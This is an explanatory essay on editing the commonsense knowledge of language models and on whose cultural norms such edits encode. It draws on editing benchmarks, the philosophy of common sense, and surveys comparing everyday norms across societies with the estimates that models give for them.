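# Whose Common Sense Is Written into a Language Model: Cultural Variation and the Risks of Editing

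## What it means to edit a language model's commonsense

Knowledge editing changes what a trained language model answers on one matter without retraining the whole model. Researchers built it for encyclopedic facts, such as who holds an office or where a building stands. Since 2023, some have also tried it on commonsense knowledge, the everyday beliefs that members of a community hold and expect one another to hold, such as the belief that soil soaks up oil or that people eat rice with dinner.

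Editing a model's commonsense is harder than it looks because a prompt can have several valid answers. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, point out that the phrase "People eat" can end with rice, meat or bread, among other things. Suppose a model nearly always answers "bread" when asked what to serve with a family dinner. A developer in Manila, whose users mostly eat rice, reports this as an error, and an engineer edits the model to answer "rice". The edit gives users in Manila a better answer, but it gives a worse one to users in Tbilisi, who had no complaint about "bread" and were not consulted.

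Whose common sense does an edit write into the model, and how does it affect the answers everyone else receives? Researchers who have noticed the problem usually propose expert review and regular audits, but it is unclear whether either would catch the case in Tbilisi. An odd dinner suggestion does little harm, but the same mistake in medical or legal advice could do a lot.

### What a model stores, and what an edit changes

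A language model produces text by calculating which words are likely to follow the words so far. This calculation depends on numbers called parameters, or weights, and even a small model has hundreds of millions of them. Franzen (2026) explains in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that conventional training sets these numbers by measuring the model's errors and calculating changes that should reduce them. The model holds a fact such as "people eat bread" as a very large set of numbers that together make "bread" the likely answer, not as a line of text that somebody typed in.

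Researchers can partly trace where such an answer comes from. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off individual neurons, the small computing units in a network, to see which ones mattered for a given fact. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, though these neurons mostly represented concepts related to that fact. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the model more likely to output "John", whether the question is about the Gospel writer or about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Altering that neuron to correct an answer about passwords might well change an answer about the Bible.

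It costs too much to change a model's training material and retrain it just to correct one answer. *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025) gives that expense as the reason for the interest in editing. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) questions whether editing works by changing real knowledge, but it also describes retraining as "prohibitively expensive".

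An edit starts from a question and a target answer, which the edit is meant to make the model give. The documentation of EasyEdit, an open-source package for editing language models, lists three uses: inserting new information (Messi's World Cup wins go from 0 to 1), updating old information (the name of the US president) and erasing private information (a phone number).

The target answer can be false. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the task with an edit that moves Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Kenya. Researchers often use false targets because a model that gives the false answer after the edit cannot have known it beforehand. The editing algorithm does not check whether the target is true, so whoever supplies it decides what the model will treat as correct.

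### Weight edits and their alternatives

A weight edit changes a model's parameters, usually only a small share of them. *K-Edit* (2025) stresses that the architecture and code stay unchanged, so the edited model runs the same way as the original. Every user of that copy gets the edited version on every query, whatever country they are in. An engineer needs access to the parameters to make such an edit. The company that built the model has this access, and so does anyone who downloads a model with public weights.

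Fine-tuning also changes parameters, but through further training. The engineer supplies examples of good answers, and the training procedure calculates the adjustments. Researchers disagree on whether this counts as editing. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a paper on medical knowledge, lists fine-tuning as one family of editing methods, while many other papers treat it as the baseline that a proper editing method should beat.

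A memory-based edit leaves the model's parameters unchanged. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) defines this family of methods as putting the new answer in an external store, which the system consults when a relevant query comes in. If the query matches no entry, the model answers as it did before. These edits are easier to undo. EasyEdit has a one-line command that undoes a single edit while keeping the others, and its documentation offers it only for GRACE, a memory-based method. However, memory-based systems are more complicated. *K-Edit* gives the example of MeLLo, which needs a database, several calls to it, and repeated prompting of the model to break a question into smaller ones.

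The simplest alternative is to put an instruction in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the user's question. A developer can write "assume that dinner comes with rice" there, and the effect lasts as long as the sentence stays. Many memory-based editing systems work similarly, by finding a stored sentence and adding it to the prompt. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) describes the two approaches as closely related.

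*Knowledge Updating?* (2025) tests a range of methods and concludes that changing a model's parameters can do more harm than good to its overall performance. It recommends leaving the model unchanged and supplying new knowledge as context. The argument is about accuracy and doesn't mention culture, but it bears on the dinner case because users who share the same parameters can still have different prompts.

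### Four measures of a good edit

One example from Gupta and colleagues can illustrate all four measures researchers use to judge an edit. Their GPT-2 models wrongly rated the statement "Soil absorbs oil" as implausible, so the target answer for the edit was "true".

| Measure | What it measures | In the soil example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often the edited model gives the target answer to the edited question | The model rates "Soil absorbs oil" as true |
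| Generality | How far the edit carries over to rewordings and similar cases that should change too | It also rates "Dirt soaks up oil" and "Soil absorbs grease" as true |
| Locality | How far answers that should not change stay as they were | Its verdicts on "Rocks absorb oil" and "Soil absorbs fire" are the same as before |
| Portability | Whether the model can use the edited knowledge in further reasoning or in another form | It accepts the reasoning "Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil" |

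(Gupta and colleagues use other names for these tests, but the fit is close.)

Let f be the original model, f\* the edited model and y\* the target answer. Reliability is the share of edited questions x for which f\*(x) = y\*. Generality is the same share for rewordings of x. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) defines locality as the share of control questions q for which f\*(q) = f(q).

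Locality measures whether the edited model's answers match those it gave before the edit, not whether they are true. *SAKE* (2025), which applies the four measures to models that process sound, states this explicitly. If the model rated "Rocks absorb oil" as true before the edit and still does afterward, it scores perfectly on locality for that statement even though the answer is wrong.

Portability is usually the hardest to achieve. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a factual example: after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should name Akshata Murty when asked who is married to the prime minister. EasyEdit's published results for Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, show how far editing methods fall short on such questions. The figures are percentages on ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions.

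| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 56.9 | 52.0 | 96.3 | 51.0 |
| ROME (weight edit) | 92.5 | 87.0 | 99.6 | 57.5 |
| SERAC (memory-based edit) | 99.5 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 57.8 |
| IKE (edits placed in the prompt) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.2 | 67.6 |

Three of the four methods nearly always produce the target answer, but none gets more than about two-thirds of the follow-up questions right. The model is old, but these results are still instructive.

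The locality column is probably less reassuring than it looks. EasyEdit also reports results for the same model on a reorganised version of ZsRE, where locality is 53.7 for ROME and 30.2 for SERAC. Much of the difference between the two sets of scores presumably comes from the choice of control questions. A locality score covers only the questions the tester chose, so a test with no questions about Georgian meals would not detect any damage the rice edit did to the model's answers about them.

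The dinner case poses a deeper problem for these measures, because the tester has to settle a cultural question before measuring anything. Suppose the engineer changes "bread" to "rice", and the model then answers "rice" to the question "What do people in Tbilisi eat with dinner?" If the question counts as a similar case that should change too, this answer improves the generality score. If the question is a case that should stay as it was, the same answer is a failure of locality. With soil and oil, it is mostly obvious which cases should change.

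The four measures are still standard in 2026, though researchers increasingly add tests of general ability. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, also tests edited models on five general benchmarks, because a long series of edits can weaken a model's existing skills. One of the five, Winogrande, tests commonsense reasoning by checking whether the model can still work out what a pronoun refers to, but it doesn't measure whether the model's answers still suit people in different countries.

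### One right answer or several

Gupta and colleagues explain the difference between facts and common sense with the Eiffel Tower and an apple. The tower is in Paris, so a model that places it elsewhere is wrong for every user, and an editor can look up the correction. An apple can be green, red, yellow, white or a shade in between, but not transparent. An edit that changed the model's answer from "red" to "green" would replace one right answer with another.

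They solve this by giving the model a complete statement and asking whether it is plausible, rather than asking for a single answer. "People eat rice" and "People eat bread" can then both be judged true. This works well for the apple example. But someone still has to label each statement true or false, and people can dispute those labels even when culture has little to do with the statement. One of the datasets they use marks "Furnishings make noise" as false, although chairs can creak.

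The apple is also an easier case than dinner. Apples come in several colours for everybody, and a person who says "red" will readily agree that "green" is fine too, but what goes with dinner depends on who is asking. A list of every acceptable answer would be accurate but of little use to someone deciding what to cook tonight, so the model has to put one answer first.

### Two ethics statements

In the ethics statement of one of the main papers on commonsense editing, Gupta and colleagues write that commonsense knowledge "is highly contextualized and varies significantly across locations and cultures". They warn that biases and stereotypes in the editing data may lead the model to make wrong and possibly harmful judgements, and that malicious actors could use editing to plant false information. They recommend curating the datasets meticulously.

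In *CONKE*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) present a more automated way of finding and editing implausible beliefs. They write that the knowledge an editor inserts must not "favor certain views over others, especially in sensitive cases such as healthcare or law". They say they use "a robust process of cross-validation with human experts" to monitor for biases, but they only propose regular audits to make sure the system's performance remains fair. They also concede that common sense lacks a stable ground truth because it is often "context-sensitive and culturally variable". They call for globally coordinated ways of editing but don't say who would coordinate them.

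### How far direct editing has spread

As of late 2026, direct editing of a model's knowledge is still mainly a research practice. There is little public evidence that any company uses weight edits to correct a deployed model's commonsense. Adoption has been slower than early publicity suggested. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* was already presenting three editing approaches to general readers in February 2023.

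Two recent experiments repaired models' skills rather than their beliefs about the world. Franzen reported that in November 2026, researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra inspect a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and rewrite about 0.016% of its weights. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, mostly because the edit stopped it from repeating itself. The strongest attempt took 20.3 hours, including nearly five lost to a service outage. Franzen describes such AI-assisted debugging as a potential workflow, not yet an established commercial capability. Two weeks later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) showed a 27-billion-parameter model editing itself, which raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points. The paper still describes language models as normally "trained once, frozen and deployed".

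There is commercial interest in editing models. The company Goodfire sells Silico, a tool for inspecting and debugging models, and Goodfire's *Our Series B* lists reliable model editing among the things its customers want. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one of its first customers is Prima Mente, a healthcare AI start-up. But Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* invites companies to request early access, and much of what the tool offers is diagnosis and better training rather than rewriting single beliefs.

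Computing time and difficulty no longer explain the limited use of weight editing. EasyEdit's developers say an edit takes around five seconds, and they released a major upgrade in July 2026. One method in the package, UltraEdit, can make 20,000 edits to a 7-billion-parameter model in five minutes. Doubts about quality are a more likely reason. *WikiBigEdit*, a benchmark of more than 500,000 question-answer pairs based on real changes to Wikidata, responds to the complaint that researchers had tested editing methods only on small or artificial sets of edits. Developers can also more easily put instructions and retrieved documents in the prompt, and they do so every day. For now, the people most likely to edit common sense in a model's weights are researchers and hobbyists with downloaded models, who don't need anyone's approval to share the results.

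## What makes a statement common sense

Writers disagree about whether common sense has to be shared by everyone. For the philosophers Thomas Reid and G. E. Moore, it is what any adult of sound mind knows, wherever they live. Social scientists such as Clifford Geertz and Alfred Schutz tie it to a community, whose members hold certain beliefs and expect one another to hold them. An engineer who changes a model's dinner answer from "bread" to "rice" treats what people eat for dinner as common sense, like the fact that soil soaks up oil. On the community view, rice with dinner could well be common sense in Manila, but on Reid's view it isn't common sense anywhere.

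### What any sound adult knows

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in his 1785 essay *Judgment*, notes that in ordinary speech a person of sense is somebody with good judgement. He concludes that common sense ought to mean the judgement that people have in common. It requires only the degree of reason that is "common to all men with whom we can transact business" (quoted in VoegelinView). Reid thinks a judge or jury can usually tell after a short conversation whether somebody has it.

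Reid holds that people use common sense only to judge self-evident propositions, which they believe as soon as they understand them, without looking for evidence. For example, someone who clearly remembers yesterday's dinner believes that it happened. A philosopher is no better at judging such matters than a day-labourer. Working out what follows from self-evident propositions is a separate skill that takes practice.

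Reid repeats at length an objection from Lord Shaftesbury, an earlier English writer. A gentleman in Shaftesbury's book complains that one nation's sense contradicts another's. If the British and the Dutch are right about politics, the Turks and the French must be wrong. Reid's immediate reply, that Shaftesbury himself went on using the phrase as if it meant something, is rather weak. He gives a better answer two chapters later, where he suggests ways to tell a real first principle from a mere prejudice. One is to show that denying the principle leads to absurdity, and another is to look for agreement across ages and nations, among both educated and uneducated people. But he thinks the majority view should prevail only after local and temporary prejudices have been put aside.

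Reid's condition excludes beliefs about what people eat at dinner. Neither a Georgian who expects bread nor a Filipino who expects rice is judging badly, so neither belief can be one of his principles. Even "Soil absorbs oil" would probably fail his test, because people learn it from spills rather than just by understanding the words.

Moore (1925), in *A Defence of Common Sense*, lists things he claims to know with certainty. He has a body, which has been on or near the earth's surface since its birth. The earth existed for many years before that, and many other people have lived on it. He has had dreams and held beliefs, some of them false. Moore adds that very many other people know the same kinds of things about themselves. He thinks philosophers who deny this undermine their own position, because saying that "we" can never know whether other people exist already assumes that they do.

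"The earth existed before I was born" and "We eat bread with dinner" both refer to the speaker, but only the first is true whoever says it. Moore claims certainty only for the kind of statement on his list. He calls the phrase "Common Sense beliefs" "extraordinarily vague" and accepts that many beliefs so called may be untrue.

### What a community expects its members to know

The American anthropologist Geertz set out the rival view in his 1975 essay "Common Sense as a Cultural System", later included in his book *Local Knowledge*. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, take from it the idea that common sense is a system of beliefs that members of a community mutually uphold. They also cite Schutz (1953) for the point that people find different things obvious because their experience differs. On this view,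 a person has common sense only relative to some group, so someone who has it in one country may lack much of it in another.

A belief is common sense only if people who deal with each other share it and know that the others share it, as Nguyen and colleagues explain. A host in Manila can serve rice without explanation because the guests expect it and the host knows that they do. If every guest expected rice but thought this was an odd habit of their own, the host would have to ask.

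Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024) distinguish general from cultural commonsense in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*. Most people worldwide share general commonsense, such as "lemons are sour". Cultural commonsense is what one group takes for granted and others may not. Their example is "wedding dresses are typically red", which they describe as a norm in China, India and Vietnam but not in Italy or France. They add that people often leave such knowledge unspoken because they assume that the other person has it too.

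The community view has a weakness that Reid's does not. Shaftesbury's gentleman thought unquestioning obedience to a ruler was nonsense, yet he admitted that many of his countrymen, and perhaps most of the world, took it for common sense. Reid could call their belief a prejudice. A follower of Geertz can report that the belief was common sense for those people and still think it false, but has to justify that judgment on grounds other than common sense. An edit can have the same problem if it faithfully represents a community's mistaken view.

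Anyone who holds the community view must also say which community counts. Reid and Moore don't face this question, because their community includes everybody. Vanrie argues in *What we all know* that Moore's common sense rests on a shared understanding of words that binds human beings into a community. If that is right, Moore is closer to Geertz than he seems, but his account still doesn't help with beliefs that differ between communities, such as those about dinner.

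### Measuring agreement

If common sense is what people believe and expect others to believe, researchers can measure it by asking people whether they agree with a statement and whether they think most others would. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts did this in a 2024 paper. They had 2,046 people each rate 50 statements chosen at random from a set of 4,407, or about 23 ratings per statement.

Let d be the share of raters who agree with a statement. The score has two parts:

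- Consensus, c = 2 × |d − 0.5|. It is 0 when raters split evenly and 1 when they all agree or all disagree.
- Awareness, a, is the share of raters who correctly predict which side the majority takes.

The statement's commonsensicality is the geometric mean of the two, m = √(c × a). If either is zero, the score is zero, so a statement can't score well just because everybody guesses the majority opinion correctly.

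Of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed, so d = 0.571 and consensus is c = 2 × 0.071 = 0.143. Even if all 21 had correctly predicted the majority, commonsensicality (m) would be only √0.143, or about 38%. Of the 22 people who rated "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed and 21 expected most others to agree. Its consensus is therefore 0.73 and its awareness 0.95, for a commonsensicality of 83%.

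Nguyen and colleagues also score individual people and models. An individual's consensus is the share of statements on which their own answer matches the majority's, and their awareness is the share on which they predict the majority correctly. The score is again the geometric mean of the two. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but predicted that most people would agree, which lowered its consensus and raised its awareness. This scoring treats the majority answer as correct even though people agreed with the statement by only 12 to 9. If two of the twelve had changed their minds, the model's disagreement would have raised its consensus instead.

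CSSLab, the research group that Watts directs, reports that plain factual statements about the physical world were the most commonsensical. What raters considered common sense varied little with their race or political leaning. Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who all agreed on the same set of statements. Most such groups included few people or few statements, so people shared less common sense than they might think. Each person never saw thousands of the statements, and Whiting and Watts used a statistical model to predict the missing answers, so this finding depends partly on how accurate those predictions were.

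Nguyen and colleagues then gave the same questions to 35 language models, ranging from an 80-million-parameter version of Flan-T5 to GPT-5. Twenty-five of them scored below the median person, and the best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people. The scores had no significant correlation with ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. All of these models are old by late 2026, so the ranking matters less than the method.

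In the second test with the models, which bears more directly on editing, Nguyen and colleagues treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that agrees. For GPT-3.5, 95% of this population agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, but only 40% expected others to agree, which gives the statement a score of √(0.90 × 0.40), or 60%. Across all the statements, the models' scores correlated with the human scores at .43 at most, compared with .60 between two random halves of the human raters. For many models, agreement leaned towards 0% or 100% even on statements that divided people. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences causes this, because it rewards a single answer. A model can therefore be overconfident about a question that divides people before anyone edits the model.

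The figure of .60 probably exaggerates how much people disagree. Each half had only about a dozen raters per statement, so chance alone would lower the correlation. The choice of statements also matters, because they included 709 aphorisms and 668 sentences from American campaign emails, which few people would offer as examples of common sense. Facts scored higher than opinions, but by only 9.4 points on average.

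A bigger limit is that all the raters were English-speaking residents of the United States, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform. The questions didn't define "most other people", so raters could have had their town or the whole world in mind. A model that falls below "the human median" is therefore below the median of these workers. The small differences by race and politics were also found only among Americans, so they give no reason to expect people in Manila and Tbilisi to agree.

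### Four sorts of claim

Much of the argument about whether common sense is shared arises because people use the term for several kinds of statement. Nguyen and colleagues had people label each statement on six contrasts, such as physical or social, and descriptive or normative. For editing a model, it helps to sort statements by what would show that they are right. The examples below come from Nguyen and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026).

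| Sort of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical regularity | Hot things will burn you | Observation, with the same result anywhere |
| Custom | Wedding dresses are typically red | What people in a named place usually do |
| Judgement of what is proper | At a dinner in India, wait for the host before you eat | What people there approve of |
| Personal preference | I'd rather start while the food is hot | Asking the person |

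The categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. Nguyen and colleagues' labellers counted "You are likely to find a shirt in closet" as a statement about the physical world. It does say where an object is, but it is true only where people have closets and keep their shirts in them. An engineer who trusted the label could apply the statement to every user as if it didn't depend on culture.

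Customs can be hard to separate from judgements of what is proper. Shen and colleagues write that people in Romania, Japan and Russia believe that "you bring a gift when you visit someone", while people in the United States and Finland do not. The sentence can describe what visitors do or mean that a visitor who comes empty-handed has been rude. Both readings could be true in one country, while in another most visitors might bring something out of habit, though nobody would mind if they didn't. Editing a model on the descriptive reading might lead to responses that reprimand users who only wanted to know what to expect.

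It is also hard to separate propriety from preference. Borah and colleagues describe a host who expects visitors to remove their shoes and a guest who feels uncomfortable doing so. The guest may fully accept that the rule exists and still want to know whether it is all right to ask for an exception.

The dinner question can be about custom or preference. Somebody in Manila who asks what to serve may want to know what people there usually serve, or may just want a meal they will enjoy. The rice edit works well for the first request, but it doesn't help someone who dislikes rice.

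### What people would do and what they think is proper

Borah and colleagues tested the boundary between propriety and preference. They recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States and gave them 63 short scenarios in which a local norm conflicted with someone's preference. Participants chose whether they would follow the norm or allow the preference, and which choice would be socially appropriate. The study collected 4,098 judgements.

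The difference between the two answers was modest overall, but its direction varied by country. Participants in Brazil and India allowed the preference for themselves more often than they thought appropriate, while those in South Africa and the United States held themselves to the norm more strictly than they thought others required. An editor who asked only "What would you do?" would therefore misjudge the norm in different directions in different countries.

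People agreed least when the scenario took place in their own country. Borah and colleagues link this to earlier research in which people saw more variety within their own group and relied on simpler pictures of others. This is a problem for the community view, at least if "community" means a country, because members seem less united about their norms than outsiders are. Foreigners chosen to check a target answer may agree with one another because they know less, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

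The study has clear limits. Participants could not choose a compromise, such as asking the host first. GPT-4o wrote the preferences, though people who checked a sample found nearly all of them plausible. Borah and colleagues wrote the scenarios mainly in English, and they acknowledge that country is a rough proxy for culture.

The language models in the study already treated these conflicts differently. Mistral-7B almost always chose the norm, while Llama-3.1-8B often chose the preference. Further training to follow instructions had pushed Mistral towards norms and Llama towards preferences. So the company that trains a model already influences how strongly it favours norms, probably without meaning to. Models could often match the majority's choice, but even the best was poor at predicting which scenarios divided people, with a correlation of 0.24. Telling a model to answer as a person of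 a given country, age and gender helped some models and made others worse.

### Is some common sense universal?

A defender of Reid can fairly object that all this variety concerns manners and meals, and that people everywhere still share a large body of common sense. This is very likely true of the most basic beliefs. The beliefs on Moore's list need no survey to confirm them, because it is hard to see how anyone could run or answer one without assuming that other people exist and live on the earth.

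Physical regularities also have a good claim to being common sense, though a regularity can hold everywhere without everyone knowing about it. Soil absorbs oil in both Tbilisi and Manila, so an edit that makes a model accept this doesn't take a correct answer away from anyone, and its content is safe for every user. There is little evidence on whether people everywhere believe such facts and expect others to believe them. Reid appeals to the agreement of nations but collected no answers from them. Shen and colleagues say that most people worldwide share general commonsense, but they tested only language models on it. Whiting and Watts found the most agreement on plain physical facts, but only among Americans.

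Customs are different, because a single counterexample shows that an expectation is not universal. For example, the expectation that a wedding dress will be red is not universal if competent adults in Italy don't share it, however many people in China and India do.

Among judgements of what is proper, the best candidates for common sense are very general rules, such as "Treat others how you want them to treat you", which is also in Nguyen and colleagues' collection. People in many countries might accept this rule, but it doesn't settle what to do. Borah and colleagues describe a person who values honesty and wonders whether to correct a coworker in public, in a place where people prefer indirect feedback. If this person would want to be corrected openly, following the rule seems to mean speaking up. The coworker, following the same rule, would have waited and hinted at the problem in private.

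## How far everyday judgements differ between and within countries

People around the world agree on a good deal of everyday etiquette. Strong evidence for this comes from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). In this survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies judged how appropriate it was to do ordinary things in ordinary places, such as singing on a bus. Their answers depended far more on the situation than on the society.

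Language models reproduce that shared core well but do much worse on the differences between societies. An engineer needs to know those differences before deciding whose answer to write into a model.

### How the survey worked

The team combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios. The behaviours range from quiet ones, such as reading a newspaper, resting or listening to music on headphones, to ones more likely to annoy somebody, such as cursing, flirting or shouting in anger. The situations include a funeral, a job interview, a library, a bus and a party. Twelve of the behaviours and all the situations come from a survey that Michele Gelfand and colleagues ran between 2000 and 2003, so the team could also look for changes over twenty years.

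Respondents rated the scenarios on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate", which the team converted to numbers from −2.5 to +2.5. Each person rated a random selection. A society's norm for a scenario is the average of its ratings, usually a few dozen of them. Some respondents also said what a person who disapproved of the behaviour would think was wrong with it: that it was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate or that it made no sense. (They could also answer "other", or that nobody would disapprove.)

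Local researchers collected the data in each society, and the co-authors include people at universities in Manila and Tbilisi.

### Agreement across societies

Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) gives the example of wearing headphones, which people all over the world consider fine in the street and wrong at a funeral. In *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, an essay for general readers, the team writes that ratings of different behaviours within one society varied much more than ratings of one behaviour across societies.

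People also agreed about the reasons. The team split the societies into a more individualistic half and a less individualistic one, and compared how often respondents in each half called a scenario vulgar. The rates in the two halves correlated at .96 across the 150 scenarios. People in both halves considered kissing in a job interview vulgar and laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate.

The design makes some of this agreement easy to find. It pairs every behaviour with every situation, so some scenarios are very odd, such as flirting at a funeral, and others are ones hardly anybody would object to, such as talking in a park. Ratings of such different scenarios are bound to differ widely, which makes the differences between societies look small by comparison. The team also asked its local collaborators to report any behaviour or situation that would be irrelevant in their society, which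 favours activities that people everywhere recognise.

More importantly for the dinner case, the survey covers what people consider proper but leaves out their customs. Respondents were asked whether eating in a restaurant is appropriate, but not what people order. Respondents in Manila and Tbilisi could give the same rating even if those in Manila expect rice and those in Tbilisi expect bread.

### Where societies differ

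Much of the difference between societies is associated with one moral dimension. Respondents answered nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause somebody pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Choosing to protect individuals over the group raised a society's score on a measure called individualistic morality. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and each additional point was associated with a rise of 0.28 in how appropriate people found the scenarios. All else equal, that would put Sweden about 0.9 points above Ethiopia on a scale five points wide.

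The gap between individualistic and other societies varies by behaviour. Individualistic societies are especially lenient about behaviour considered vulgar, such as kissing, flirting and cursing, which widens the gap. They are stricter than their general leniency would suggest about behaviour that bothers others, which narrows it. In their essay, the team note that societies with stricter norms about talking at the movies have looser norms about laughing in the park. Treating a country as simply strict or permissive and adjusting all its answers the same way would therefore be a mistake.

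The survey probably understates how far societies disagree about vulgar behaviour. To satisfy local ethics committees, collaborators in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait omitted the questions about kissing, and those in Kuwait also omitted the questions about flirting. Respondents there might well have given these behaviours some of the lowest ratings.

*Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026) takes the moral explanation further. Its model uses how much concern a behaviour arouses, what type of concern it is and how much each society cares about that type to predict 88% of the variance in the 150 norms across the 90 societies. Most of that variance lies between scenarios, however, so a model could score highly by predicting how norms differ between settings such as funerals and parties, yet miss much of what separates one country from another.

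Norms also change, though slowly. In the 22 societies that the team compared over time, ratings of crying rose in every society, by 0.56 points on average. Ratings of listening to headphones rose by 0.48, and ratings of flirting and arguing fell by about a third of a point. A target answer that matched a society's norms twenty years ago could now be slightly wrong.

### Who answered

The respondents in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* were young, with an average age of 27. Students made up 55% of the sample and non-students 23.5%, with no information on the rest. Collaborators recruited people through email, social media and survey companies, so the samples do not represent whole populations. Only about 61% of respondents passed the attention checks, but the main results held when the team excluded the others.

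*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), a follow-up paper, reports two reassuring findings about the sample. Respondents' views on God, gender equality and personal freedom differed between societies much as they do in nationally representative surveys, with correlations of .73 to .85. In 54 societies with enough students, averages based on students alone correlated at .98 with those based on all respondents.

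The first check is useful, but it concerns broad values, and a sample that is typical of its country on religion could still be unusual on swearing at work. The second is weaker than it looks because students made up 70% of the average society's sample, so the two averages come largely from the same people. Students in different countries may also be more alike than their grandparents are. If so, the true differences between societies are larger than those the survey measured.

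### What models predict for each society

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling gave the same 150 scenarios to GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt named a society and asked the model to estimate the average rating that people there would give. They ran each combination of society and scenario five times and compared the average estimates with the survey results.

The researchers measured how well a model's estimates matched the pattern of differences between societies, and how well they matched the size of those differences. For pattern, they correlated the estimates with the survey ratings across societies. For size, they divided the standard deviation of the estimates by that of the ratings. They calculated both measures for each scenario and then averaged each across scenarios. For example, suppose three societies rate singing on a bus at −1, 0 and 1, and a model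 estimates −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The correlation is perfect, but the estimated differences are half their actual size.

| Model | Estimated differences as a share of measured ones | The same, corrected for survey noise | Average correlation across societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 54% | .27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 47% | .24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 52% | .23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 51% | .33 |

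All four models' estimates varied across societies only about half as much as the survey results did. The spread of the estimates averaged 0.25 to 0.29 points, which suggests that the measured spread was a little over half a point. The correlations are also low. The survey averages contain some chance error, so even perfect knowledge would give a correlation of only about .90, but that explains little of the shortfall.

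Results for a single country are very different. According to *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, six models clearly outperformed people at estimating American norms across 555 scenarios. The norms came from a survey of 555 Americans, with about 40 ratings per scenario, described in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025).

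Both results can be true because most of what a model needs to estimate one country's norms is the same everywhere. A model that used the worldwide average for every society would still be right about headphones at funerals. Within a single society, the four models' estimates correlated with the survey at .83 to .87 across scenarios. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to a society's norms than 82% of respondents there, and GPT-5.4 came closer than 46%. A developer who tested a model on one country at a time could easily conclude that it estimated every country's norms accurately.

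The models did better on behaviours that people often call vulgar. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but only .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgarity, which would give models more to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but 15 behaviours are too few to settle it. If it is right, models would miss the differences that people take for granted and don't comment on, which matters because common sense consists largely of such unstated assumptions.

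The models' estimates were also more accurate for more developed countries. Most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied across scenarios. When the researchers looked only at how each society differed from the world average, the models did no better for the West than for Asia. Their greater accuracy for more developed countries therefore doesn't show that they have learned more about what makes those countries different.

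The models were also poor at estimating historical change. The researchers asked them to estimate the norms twenty years earlier and checked whether they correctly identified which scenarios had become more acceptable. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction right about half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 65% of the time, compared with 56% for simply guessing that every norm had loosened.

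It is unclear why the estimates bunch together. The models may lack the knowledge, or the prompts may fail to draw it out. Asking the question more directly or using a scale from 0 to 100 didn't solve the problem. All four models have successors by now, so the exact scores will date, but GPT-5.4 showed no improvement over GPT-5. (The two ran with different reasoning settings, which makes that comparison rough.)

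### Asking in the local language

The survey used local languages but the main prompts were in English, which may have put the models at a disadvantage. When the researchers repeated part of the test in local languages, for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, average correlations rose by .04 to .12. The differences between societies in the models' answers also grew, which removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in their size.

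Claude Opus 4.6's estimated differences between the societies grew from 41% to 82% of the measured size, but it ordered the societies only slightly better. Its correlation with the survey rose from .24 to .29.

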